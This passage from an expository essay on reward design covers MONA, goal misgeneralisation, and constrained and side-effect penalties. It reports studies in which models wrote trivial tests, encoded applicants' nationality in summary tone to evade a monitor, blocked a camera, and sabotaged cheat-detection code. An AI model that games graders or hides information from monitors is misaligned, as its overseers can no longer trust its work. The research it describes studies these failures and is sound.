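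The theorem also assumes that each total is the true sum of the values the designer places on the steps. If she values only right answers, the steps before the answer have no value to recover. If she also values sound reasoning, each total has to include it, so someone must already have checked the reasoning. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that checking only answers will teach a model to reason soundly.

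### When step rewards and outcomes agree

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give the exact condition under which training on steps preserves the best outcome. Let h be everything that has happened in an episode so far. One set contains the actions in h that allow the highest total process reward from there on, and another contains the actions that allow the best expected outcome. According to their Proposition 5.1, every policy that is best for the process reward is also best for the outcome if and only if

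best actions for the process reward ⊆ best actions for the outcome

in every history h. The condition fails if the process reward favours a worse action, and also if it rates a worse action equal to the best one, because the policy may then choose either.

This result follows almost directly from the definitions, but it gives designers a useful test. The condition concerns the total of all later rewards, so a strange grade for one step does no harm if later grades make up for it. The process reward may also rule out some of the actions that are best for the outcome. Suppose a model gets 1 for a right answer and loses 0.1 for each unsound step. If it can always reach the right answer soundly, the penalty only affects its choice between equally successful solutions.

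Suppose the model has a 70 per cent chance of being right if it guesses and a 50 per cent chance if it reasons soundly. With a penalty of 0.1 for guessing, guessing returns 0.6 and sound reasoning 0.5, so the model should guess. With a penalty above 0.2, it should reason soundly, and the condition fails. This is a defect if sound steps matter only because they tend to produce right answers, but someone who values soundness for its own sake may have chosen the penalty to get this result.

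Wu and colleagues tested the condition with a simple task whose best policy can be calculated. The agent has to identify a hidden target. It can consult tools that give unreliable evidence at a cost, and it can answer at any time. The experimenters varied the tools, costs and limits between episodes, so the agent couldn't memorise a fixed sequence of calls.

A reward for immediate progress can discourage useful tool calls. Suppose an agent is 80 per cent sure that the target is A rather than B, and each tool is right three times out of four. If one tool points to B, the chance of B rises only to 43 per cent, so the agent should still answer A. A single call therefore can't improve the answer, and a grader that looks only one step ahead would count it as wasted effort. But if two tools both point to B, the chance of B rises to 69 per cent. An agent that answers B only in that case is right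 86 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent without the tools, so making two calls is worthwhile if they take little effort.

The researchers trained small models with different rewards and compared their choices with those of several known strategies. Models trained on outcomes behaved most like the best policy. Models trained on immediate progress behaved most like a strategy that looks one step ahead. A third group, trained on step rewards that included potential-based shaping and met the condition, also behaved most like the best policy.

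In another experiment, Wu and colleagues varied how much later progress counted towards the grade for the current step. A weight of 0 counted only immediate progress, and a weight of 1 counted later progress in full. As the weight rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the trained models went from resembling the one-step strategy to resembling the best policy. The last violations of the condition disappeared from the test cases between 0.90 and 0.95, and raising the weight further towards 1 made almost no difference.

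The difference between outcome training and immediate-progress training also appeared in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that read descriptions of the tools in ordinary English, and it persisted when the researchers reworded the descriptions. But the descriptions gave each tool's exact reliability, and the researchers wrote the step rewards by hand. The experiments therefore show how a known mismatch changes behaviour, but they don't measure how often learned graders cause one.

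### Practice in late 2026

Wu and colleagues describe both outcome and process rewards as common in training language-model agents, and the recent agents trained with subgoals used both. The companies with the most capable models publish little about how they combine the two, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the mixture is process rewards.

Developers also check steps without training on the results of those checks. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) describes a system for answering questions about financial reports that checks the intermediate arithmetic and the source of each citation as it answers. The checker has no correct answer to compare against, so it has to assess the steps themselves. Because the system is no longer learning, it can't learn to pass the checks with bad work.

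### Judging by foresight

People concerned with AI safety have a different reason to supervise steps, which Ought, a non-profit research laboratory, set out in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). Ought wants people to be able to trust AI systems because they understand how the systems do a task. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work before it had ever been in space for a similar reason: they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. An AI system of this kind would divide a long task into small tasks that make sense separately, and people would supervise each one.

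Its example is a review of the evidence on iron supplements. The system clarifies the question, searches for studies, discards those that are irrelevant or badly designed, and combines the rest. These steps can be judged without waiting to see whether a patient gets better. This is useful for questions such as the effect of a policy over thirty years, where the outcome arrives too late to use for training.

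Ought's other argument applies when developers can measure outcomes. Corrupting the sensors or institutions behind the measurement may be easier for a sufficiently capable system than doing the work. Nothing pushes the system towards this if each part was chosen because someone understood why it would do its job well.

Ought uses "process" to mean more than soundness. It compares two ways to train an adviser on business decisions. One rewards decisions that led to high profits, and the other rewards decisions that look good to a careful supervisor beforehand. The supervisor may approve a product launch only because she expects it to make money, so her judgement can be entirely instrumental. Her judgement depends on what she can foresee, whereas a progress grade depends on what happened when somebody carried out the decision.

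Ought concedes that training a whole system on its results can almost always improve any single measure, and that systems trained this way have outperformed structured systems for vision and language. It worries that once developers start optimising for results, the parts of a system lose their separate meanings, which are hard to restore. It also hopes that a system supervised by process could reject changes that would make it less understandable. This is the weakest part of the argument, because the system's maintainers would face commercial pressure to accept those changes.

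### How MONA works

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned judgement by foresight into a training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through a plan that nobody wanted and that takes at least two steps.

Under MONA, an action gets no credit for the rewards of later steps. It gets credit only for its own reward, which has two parts:

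reward for a step = immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, so the agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not thoroughness. This grade counted a tenth as much as the reward for the code. Suppose demanding tests and trivial tests both get full marks, but the code passes 60 per cent of the demanding tests and all the trivial ones. With ordinary training, writing demanding tests earns 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, while writing trivial tests earns 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. Under MONA, the test-writing step earns 0.1 either way, so training doesn't favour trivial tests.

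Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards. Ordinary training led the model to write trivial tests, and its code scored well on them but badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but wrote better code.

In the second experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way did better than it could have without knowing the nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor, because it had learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone. When a Welsh teacher asked for $5,000, the summary described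 the loan as small compared with her income. For an otherwise identical English teacher, it emphasised how little money she had left after expenses. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

Training against a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning less informative, so some developers read it without rewarding or penalising it. But in this experiment, the hidden code did not require the penalty. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it, and it still used the code. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

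In the third experiment, an agent on a simple grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera watched the hole and ended the episode when it saw a box go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and earn reward for both. An agent trained with MONA pushed in a single box, as intended. If the approval was noisy, the MONA agent sometimes failed at the task, but letting it plan a few steps ahead could restore good performance without the cheating.

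The approval must not depend on the actual outcome. In a variation of the loan experiment, a trial run replaced the overseer's judgement. A fixed copy of the model read the summary and made the decision, and the model in training learned to signal nationality to the copy. A progress grade also comes from such trial runs, so it would reward this hidden code for the same reason it rewards a lucky guess.

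MONA only stops training from rewarding an action for consequences the overseer didn't foresee. It doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. The method also doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid bad plans it picked up in some other way.

### Would such a system be too weak to matter?

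The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that supervision of this kind would stop training from reinforcing small, unnoticed grabs for power, but he doubts that a system trained this way could do anything significant. He raised this objection before DeepMind named its method, in response to a version Holden Karnofsky described.

Byrnes's main reason is that an agent in the middle of a long project knows things its supervisor doesn't. Suppose an AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask a supplier at what temperature it tempers its bolts. That could be an excellent question, but the supervisor would have to know a great deal about the design to tell. A human engineer wants the project to go well, or at least expects to deal with the consequences if it doesn't, whereas the agent has learned only to make its next proposal look good. The supervisor therefore has to pick out the one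 useful proposal from thousands that look similar, and Byrnes thinks this could require redoing much of the project.

He sees a particular problem with gathering information. Suppose the agent proposes to buy a $225 document on laser safety because it is unsure about a rule. Whether the document is worth the money depends on what the agent already knows, which the supervisor cannot see. The agent may claim to be unsure because that makes the proposal look better. The supervisor can reward only questions that seem likely to resolve the agent's uncertainty, and these may differ from the questions that actually would resolve it.

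Finally, no supervisor would reward a good action whose merits people cannot see. Both sides cite a move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would probably never find such a move. They accept this limitation to exclude harmful strategies that people cannot understand either.

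Supporters of training on steps have several replies to the objection that it sacrifices too much capability. The overseer need not be able to carry out a plan herself, because judging a proposal is usually easier than coming up with one. The agent can also explain its proposal before she grades it, although this gives it more opportunity to mislead her. For an important decision, she could consult a research team or a prediction market. But traders who noticed a code hidden in a loan summary might predict a high score instead of reporting the code, so she would have to make sure that the forecasters share her aims.

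They also prove two theorems about performance. If the approval equals the true value of each resulting state under the best policy, MONA finds the best policy. If it equals the true value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. This shows that short-sighted training doesn't in itself make an agent weak. But the theorems don't answer Byrnes's objection, because they assume that the overseer can value each state correctly, and he thinks she can't do that in the middle of somebody else's project.

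The programming experiment is a better reply. When the measured outcome is misleading, an agent that is worse at pursuing it can do better work, so comparing rewards overstates MONA's disadvantage. But this task had only two steps, and the overseer could see everything relevant to each. The loan task also had two steps. The grid task needed longer plans, but the researchers could calculate the approval from a policy they already knew to be good.

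Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking. They suggest it for cases where even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable. Developers can also compromise by limiting each step to what the overseer can evaluate, or by giving the agent credit for rewards a few steps ahead. We don't yet know whether any such compromise would produce a useful aeroplane designer. To find out, someone would need to run a project long enough for the agent to learn much that its overseer doesn't know, and then check the finished design by a standard that neither used in training.

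## Why do agents come to pursue a means for its own sake?

Mill's miser came to want money for its own sake, although nobody rewarded him for hoarding it. The agent in Montezuma's Revenge stayed on the ladder for a simpler reason, which was that its learned reward was too high there. But an agent can also come to pursue a means for its own sake when its reward is exactly what the designer intended. To find out whether this has happened, an observer has to separate the means from its result and see which one the agent pursues.

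### Spoiling the food

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may do so in order to eat, or only because pressing in that box has been rewarded before, without any expectation of food. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested which explanation was right by making the food unpleasant after the rats had learned to press.

Their rats earned one type of food by pressing a lever and received another type whatever they did. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) explain in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* that the experimenters created the aversion by pairing the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Finally, the rats could press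 the lever again, but it no longer produced anything, so they could not learn during the test that pressing now had a bad result.

The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group. Later tests confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong, so a stronger aversion in one group did not cause the difference. The rats must have known that pressing produced that particular food and used this knowledge when they no longer wanted it. Psychologists call such behaviour goal-directed. They call behaviour a habit if it persists after the outcome has lost its value.

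The same animal can act both for a goal and out of habit. In a passage quoted in the lecture slides *minor action puzzle*, Dickinson recalls that some lever pressing survived the devaluation of the food, and that he and Adams suspected it was habitual. Later experiments found that rats kept pressing for devalued food after extensive training. Dickinson argued in 1985 that a well-trained rat presses so steadily that it no longer experiences what happens when it presses more or less, so it loses track of the connection between pressing and food. On his account, the persistent pressing doesn't depend on the amount of practice as such.

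Habits of this kind have been much harder to produce in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts. In one, students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, and the experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist. Students who had 33 practice trials for each signal were no more likely to keep protecting the disconnected wrist than students who had two.

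An agent may also persist because it still values the outcome. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) point out that people who have eaten their fill of a snack may keep earning it to eat later. They used money instead, and changed one outcome from a gain to a loss. Most of their 107 participants then adjusted their behaviour, whether they had practised for one day or three. Persistence was more common among those who had misunderstood the change.

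A third possibility is that the agent now values the step for its own sake. The devaluation test can't distinguish this from a habit, because the behaviour persists in both cases. One way to tell them apart is to block the usual route to the step. If the lever were moved to the other side of the box, a rat that valued pressing should look for it, while a rat with a fixed habit might keep pawing at the old spot.

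### Motives that outlive their origin

The psychologist Gordon Allport thought that adults have many such detached motives. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), he describes a former sailor who longs for the sea. The man may first have gone to sea to earn a living, but he is now a wealthy banker and the longing is as strong as ever. Allport called such motives functionally autonomous because the original need explains how they began but no longer keeps them going.

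Allport describes this change but doesn't explain how it happens. The sailor may also long for the sea because he misses the company or freedom he found there, in which case the sea is still a means to something he wants. To rule this out, Allport would have to test whether the sailor would accept a substitute with the same company and freedom, just as we asked whether the owner of a mink coat would accept an equally useful parka.

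### Values that are out of date

We can see one mechanism in detail in a Q-learner, which builds its estimates from past results but compares only those estimates when it acts.

Suppose the delivery robot receives no penalty for crossing the flower bed, and has learned that the route through it is worth 9 and the path 7.29. The customer then moves away, so delivery earns nothing. The robot continues to learn, moving each stored value halfway towards what it experiences.

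| | Start to flower bed | Flower bed to door | Start to path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the customer leaves | 9 | 10 | 7.29 |
| After one wasted trip | 9 | 5 | 7.29 |
| After two wasted trips | 6.75 | 2.5 | 7.29 |

The first wasted trip changes only the value of the last step. The second lowers the value of entering the flower bed, because the next step is now worth less. On its third trip, the robot therefore takes the path to the same empty house. It makes five trips that way before the path's value falls far enough for the robot to return to the flowers.

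A robot that stores its map separately from the reward can respond as soon as the reward is removed. It recalculates the value of every route with a reward of zero and stays where it is, because no route is worth taking. Shea (2008) describes the same contrast in animals and people. A system that relies on stored action values changes its behaviour only after considerable experience of missing rewards, whereas an immediate response to devaluation distinguishes goal-directed control.

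Rats can also respond to devaluation at one step but not another. Balleine and his co-workers trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar solution. Half of the rats received lithium chloride, which made them ill, immediately after drinking the solution. The others received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats that had received it immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as much. In another experiment, all the rats became ill immediately, but some tasted the sugar again before the test. These rats also performed the first action less.

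The last step also loses its value first in the robot's table, but for a different reason. The rats received no sugar in the test, so they could not learn from wasted trips. Balleine and colleagues think that actions close to the reward respond directly to its loss of value, while earlier actions respond only after the animal has experienced that it no longer likes the result.

Outdated values eventually fade in an agent that keeps learning. But designers often stop training an agent before they release it, and its stored values then stop changing. A robot with its learning switched off would keep driving to the empty house indefinitely.

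### Keys and chests

In the robot's case, the world changed after training. An agent can also learn to pursue a means because it never needed to distinguish the means from the goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a game in which an agent explores a maze, picks up keys and uses them to open chests. Opening a chest uses up one key. The agent receives a reward for each chest it opens and none for picking up keys.

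The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that looked for keys and opened chests along the way did well. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although this only delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the collected keys displayed in the corner of the screen.

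The reward was correct throughout, but it barely distinguished wanting keys from wanting open chests, which was the difference that mattered in the test. In a training maze with 5 keys and 10 chests, for example, the agent can open at most 5 chests and must find every key to do so. The two goals therefore lead to nearly the same behaviour. In a test maze with 10 keys and 5 chests, an agent that wants open chests can ignore 5 of the keys.

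Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where the agent remains competent in a new situation but appears to pursue the wrong goal. The key collector could find its way through mazes it had never seen, so it was not just repeating a sequence of moves. Its behaviour therefore looks more like the pursuit of an end than a rat's habit does. But several goals might explain the same behaviour, and the researchers claim only that collecting keys is a plausible one.

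### How many exceptions does training need?

The obvious remedy is to include training situations in which pursuing the means doesn't achieve the goal. In the game CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained only with coins somewhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level when tested.

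Agents can still learn the wrong goal when 2 per cent of training levels are exceptional. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of exceptional levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. In their version of keys and chests, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of levels separated keys from chests. In another game, where a mouse had to learn to look for cheese instead of the dish it usually lay on, 1 per cent was enough to prevent the wrong goal.

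They also prove why training on a few levels that separate the means from the goal may not stop an agent from pursuing the means. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and one level in 100 separates the two. An agent that pursues the means everywhere loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the agent's average return is within 0.01 of the best possible, it can therefore produce this agent.

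Their remedy is to look for levels with high regret, where the agent falls far short of the best possible return. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese isn't on the dish, so training concentrates on those exceptions. This usually worked with fewer exceptions than ordinary training needed. But calculating regret requires the best possible return, which the method usually estimates from the best result so far. In the keys and chests environment, the agent rarely did well by chance when chests were scarce, so the estimates were poor and one version of the method did worse than ordinary training. When the researchers calculated the best possible return exactly, their most flexible method worked with every nonzero share of exceptions they tried.

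Designers don't have that exact figure for most tasks. They may also not know which means the agent will confuse with the goal. The regret method doesn't require this knowledge, but it does require a correct reward in the exceptional cases.

### Proxies learned because they are useful

Evan Hubinger and colleagues had predicted failures like these in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They considered a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. Training selects such a system for its performance, so its own objective only has to produce good performance in training. If the objective does this but differs from the designer's, they call it a proxy.

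"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes two ways in which pursuing a proxy can achieve the designer's goal in training. The designer's goal may be a side effect of pursuing the proxy. For example, a cleaning robot might want to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. This cleans the floor in training, but the robot would scatter the dust again if that gave it another floor to sweep. The designer's goal may also be a means to the proxy. A robot that wants dust in its vacuum cleaner would clean the floor because that is the easiest way to get dust, until it discovers that the soil in a potted plant is an easier source.

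Hubinger and colleagues also explain why training might favour a proxy over the real goal. Evolution selects for reproductive success, but a baby that stubs its toe doesn't have to calculate how the injury will affect the number of its descendants. Pain is quicker to compute and uses information the baby already has. Keys have a similar advantage because the agent finds them earlier and more often than it opens chests.

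This account explains the keys experiment well, but the experiment doesn't confirm all of it. Langosco and colleagues say they did not show that their agents search for ways to achieve an internal objective. A network that had learned to turn towards keys whenever it saw them might behave the same way.

### Do agents want reward?

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that even a very capable agent need not give up such proxies and pursue the reward itself. In the common training methods he discusses, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. The agent doesn't have to represent the reward or care about it.

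Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reward an agent for putting rubbish in a bin. The agent is dealing with rubbish when it is rewarded, so training strengthens its tendency to notice and pick up rubbish. If the agent later learns about the button, it may understand that pressing the button would make it want to do so more. But that gives it no reason to press the button now, just as knowing how heroin works gives most people no reason to take it.

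The keys experiment supports part of this argument, since the agent was rewarded only for chests but came to pursue keys. But there are good objections to extending the argument to every agent. One is that some systems do represent reward. DeepMind's MuZero learns to predict future rewards and searches for moves that lead to high totals, so its planning targets reward in a straightforward sense. Another is that an agent that continues to learn has to choose between exploiting what it knows and trying something new, and that choice is hard to explain without some measure the agent is trying to increase.

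Another objection is that when a proxy and the reward require different behaviour in training, a policy that pursues the reward scores at least as well as one that pursues the proxy. Enough varied training should therefore favour agents that work out what the reward depends on and aim at that. Turner can reply that training strengthens only behaviour that the agent tries, so an agent that never presses the button doesn't learn to want it. This reply is reasonable for a robot that knows nothing about its training, but weaker for a language model, because before reinforcement learning begins it has already been trained on text about reward and how companies train models.

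### What language models learn from cheating

In *School of Reward Hacks* (August 2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues trained language models on about a thousand examples of harmless tasks in which the response exploited a flawed grading method, for instance by filling a text with words the grader was known to count. Afterwards, the models exploited graders in new kinds of task, and when they could choose a grader, they preferred a less knowledgeable one. This looks more like an interest in the score than a habit of repeating certain words. But the models learned by imitating examples, so the experiment doesn't show how often reinforcement learning would have the same effect.

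In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks where cheating worked. One trick was to end the program early with a signal that counted as success. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to do things it had not been rewarded for. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time.

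Adding a single line to the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable reduced the model's wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, although it still cheated on almost every task. The rewards and most of the rewarded behaviour were the same, but what the model learned depended on whether that behaviour counted as a violation. This supports Turner's view that reward alone doesn't determine what an agent comes to pursue. It also suggests that the model had learned something broader than to pursue passing tests, perhaps a general picture of itself as a system that breaks rules.

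Neither experiment settles whether the models valued cheating for its own sake. A closer equivalent of the rat experiment would be to convince a trained model that nobody will run the tests, and see whether it still writes code to cheat on them.

### When a love of means pays

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto found a reason to reward an agent for more than reaching the goal. They distinguished fitness, the measure by which the designer judges an agent's whole life, from the reward that the agent learns from. They then searched for the reward that produces the highest fitness.

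In one experiment, an agent lived on a small grid with two boxes. To eat, it had to find a closed box, open it and eat on the next step, before the food got away. Fitness was the number of times it ate. In one version, the boxes contained no food during the first half of the agent's life.

An agent rewarded only for eating has nothing to learn from during that first half. The best rewards the search found also encouraged the agent to open boxes, even though doing so did not yet improve its fitness. By the time food appeared, these agents were already skilled at opening boxes, and over their whole lives they ate more than agents rewarded for fitness alone.

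Such an agent would fail a devaluation test because it opens boxes that contain no food, but the same behaviour is part of what makes it successful. The benefit depends on the agent having limited time and computation. Without those limits, an agent rewarded for eating could work out the best behaviour by itself. The benefit also depends on food eventually turning up. If the boxes stayed empty, the same reward would only waste the agent's time, and a designer who had found that reward by searching under the old conditions would have to search again.

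Potential-based shaping also helps a limited learner, but it later subtracts every bonus it adds, so the agent has no lasting reason to value opening boxes for its own sake. The rewards in this experiment gave the agent one. They suit a designer who can test many rewards over complete lifetimes and expects future conditions to be similar.

### Where are an agent's values?

The box-opening agent receives a reward for opening boxes, while the robot that drives to an empty house has only a stored expectation. One might say that the first agent values its means for its own sake, while the second agent's expectation is merely out of date. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (Aronowitz, 2024) considers this kind of view, on which rewards represent what an agent values for its own sake and Q-values represent what it values as a means.

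Aronowitz thinks this leaves something out, because an agent has to divide the world into situations and options before it can assign values. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer cares about the rule against mixing meat and dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. If she asked instead whether to have something spicy, she might eat a different lunch. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent, and that part of what she values lies in how she divides up her options.

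Aronowitz argues that these divisions carry information about values that an agent's present rewards don't contain. Language, culture and personal history influence the divisions. For example, when people watch films of someone moving, French speakers are more likely than German speakers to mark a change of direction as a new event. But if an engineer chooses a maze-solving robot's categories because they are the best ones for its reward, the categories reflect only that reward.

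The evidence shows that people's categories have other sources, but not that the categories are values. Aronowitz says she knows of no study that looks for traces of past values in the way people divide up their options. Even in her own example, the category may not be a value. Hamza cares about birds but compares windows by the number of panes, although he knows that the coating matters more to birds. Aronowitz calls him ambivalent, but it would be simpler to call him a careless bird lover. We could test this by reminding him about the coating. If he immediately changes his order, he seems to have wanted to protect birds all along.

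An agent's stored expectations of reward are not a reliable guide to what it pursues either. The CoinRun agent had two parts, a policy that chose its moves and a value function that estimated future reward to train the policy. The value function gave its highest estimates when the agent was next to the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. If the agent had been pursuing what its value function rated most highly, it would have stopped there, but it kept going all 114 times it reached the wall.

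## How should an agent be judged that reaches its goal by unacceptable means?

The CoinRun agent pursued a goal its designers had not intended. An agent can also pursue the intended goal but do something unacceptable on the way, as the delivery robot does when it crushes the tulips to arrive two steps sooner. Its designer can subtract a penalty from the reward each time the robot crosses the tulips, limit how often it may cross them, or leave the reward unchanged and report the robot's conduct separately from its deliveries.

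If the owner penalises the robot for crossing the flowers, she sets how much reward it loses per crossing, and the number of crossings depends on how much the shortcut saves. If she instead limits the number of crossings, the penalty needed to enforce that limit can vary. She can also have the crossings reported separately, as in "100 parcels delivered, 30 of them through the flowers". This doesn't affect training, but it lets her decide whether to keep the robot.

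### Limiting the number of crossings

The standard model for limits is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. Each step has a cost as well as a reward. If J_R(π) is the expected return of a policy π and J_C(π) is its expected total cost, the agent should

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where d is the limit. A designer can add further costs, each with its own limit.

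Suppose entering the flower bed has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.2, so the robot may cross in at most 20 per cent of its runs. Crossing returns 9 and the path returns 7.29. A robot that crosses with probability p has an expected return of 7.29 + 1.71p, which is highest within the limit at p = 0.2, where it equals 7.632. A robot that always takes the same route either breaks the limit or gets an expected return of only 7.29. Without a limit, a finite problem always has a best policy that is deterministic, but here the best policy has to choose between the two routes at random.

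Algorithms usually find such a policy by turning the limit into a price. They use the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

where the multiplier λ, which is never negative, is the charge for each unit of cost. The algorithm looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible and the multiplier that makes this maximum as small as possible. For the parcel robot,

L = 7.29 + 1.71p − λ(p − 0.2)

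The robot should always cross if λ is below 1.71 and never cross if λ is above it. At exactly 1.71, the terms in p cancel, and L is 7.632 whatever the robot does. The multiplier also measures how much expected return the owner gives up by keeping the limit, since each extra percentage point of crossings would add 0.0171.

But a fixed penalty of 1.71 does not guarantee that the robot stays within the limit. With that penalty, the robot scores 7.29 by either route, so it has no reason to prefer crossing in one run out of five to crossing every time. Training algorithms therefore keep adjusting λ, raising it when the robot crosses too often and lowering it when the robot crosses less often than the limit allows. If the robot always takes the route that scores higher under the current λ, it will switch back and forth between the bed and the path. Over a long period of training, it will cross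 in 20 per cent of runs on average, but its final policy may be to cross every time. The designer has to check the final policy, or build one that mixes several of the earlier ones.

A limit, unlike a fixed penalty, still holds when the goal is worth more. If the parcel is worth 100, the multiplier rises to 17.1 and the robot still crosses in one run in five.

This limit protects less than a side constraint in ethics, because it allows some crossings. It also applies to the average over all runs, so the robot can flatten one gardener's tulips every morning and still meet the limit by sparing other gardens. A limit of zero rules out all crossings, but if every route leads through flowers, no delivery is permissible, and the robot needs the option of staying at the depot.

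### Side effects that nobody listed

A designer can only set a price or a limit for harms she has thought of. Safety researchers therefore looked for a general penalty on disturbing the environment. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe an agent that would break a vase by taking the shortest route across a room, and another that has to break eggs to make an omelette. The first agent should go around the vase, but the second should break the eggs. A constraint against ever making the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette however much anyone wanted it, so they preferred a penalty:

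r − β × d(s′, b)

Here s′ is the state after the agent's action, b is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far s′ deviates from b, and β sets the size of the penalty. Their measure, relative reachability, is

d(s′, b) = average over all states x of max(R(b, x) − R(s′, x), 0)

where R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. If travel time doesn't matter, R is 1 when the agent can be sure of getting there and 0 when it can never get there. The penalty therefore grows with the number of states that the action puts out of reach.

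If the robot can always drive back to where it was, even after delivering, we can ignore its position and distinguish only four states, by whether the flowers are intact and whether the parcel has arrived. We compare each step with standing still. Entering the bed makes two of the four states unreachable, which adds a penalty of β/2, and delivering the parcel afterwards removes one more, which adds β/4. On the path, the delivery itself removes two states, for a penalty of β/2. With the usual discount, the route through the bed returns 9 − 0.725β and the path returns 7.29 − 0.3645β. The robot takes the path once β exceeds about 4.7, but above 20 it stays at home, because the penalty applies to the delivery as well as the flowers. A designer who has never thought about flowers has no obvious way to find the lower threshold of 4.7.

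The choice of baseline also causes problems. If the agent compares everything with the starting state, it has a reason to prevent changes it should leave alone. In one of Krakovna and her co-workers' test environments, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, and the agent takes the dish off the belt because the sushi can't be restored once the person eats it. The agent could instead compare the world with what would have happened if it had never acted. But then an agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off the end of a belt collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt, since the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

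They avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, then projecting both cases forward to catch delayed effects. With this baseline, relative reachability did well in all three of their main test environments. But the baseline can fail to penalize some side effects. In their example, an agent is driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing would crash the car, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in it.

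The experiments are a proof of concept in tiny grid worlds, where a program can calculate the reachability of every state from every other. The researchers chose β by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences. A designer who could calculate that score would have little need for a general penalty.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured disturbance by what the agent could still achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of additional reward functions and penalises an action a in proportion to

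Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

where Qᵢ is the return the agent could get under the i-th additional reward. The reasoning is that breaking a machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designer really had in mind. The additional rewards can therefore be random, and in these grid worlds five were enough.

The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to earn almost any reward. But the simplest version of the method failed the off-switch test. With a discount of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250 to an agent that earns 1 per step. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. Disabling it immediately therefore counts as a change of only 1. Versions that plan several steps ahead can detect the full difference. Above a certain weight,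 the penalty also kept the agent from ever finishing its task, as a large β did with the parcel robot, because reaching the goal ended the episode and with it the agent's ability to earn anything else.

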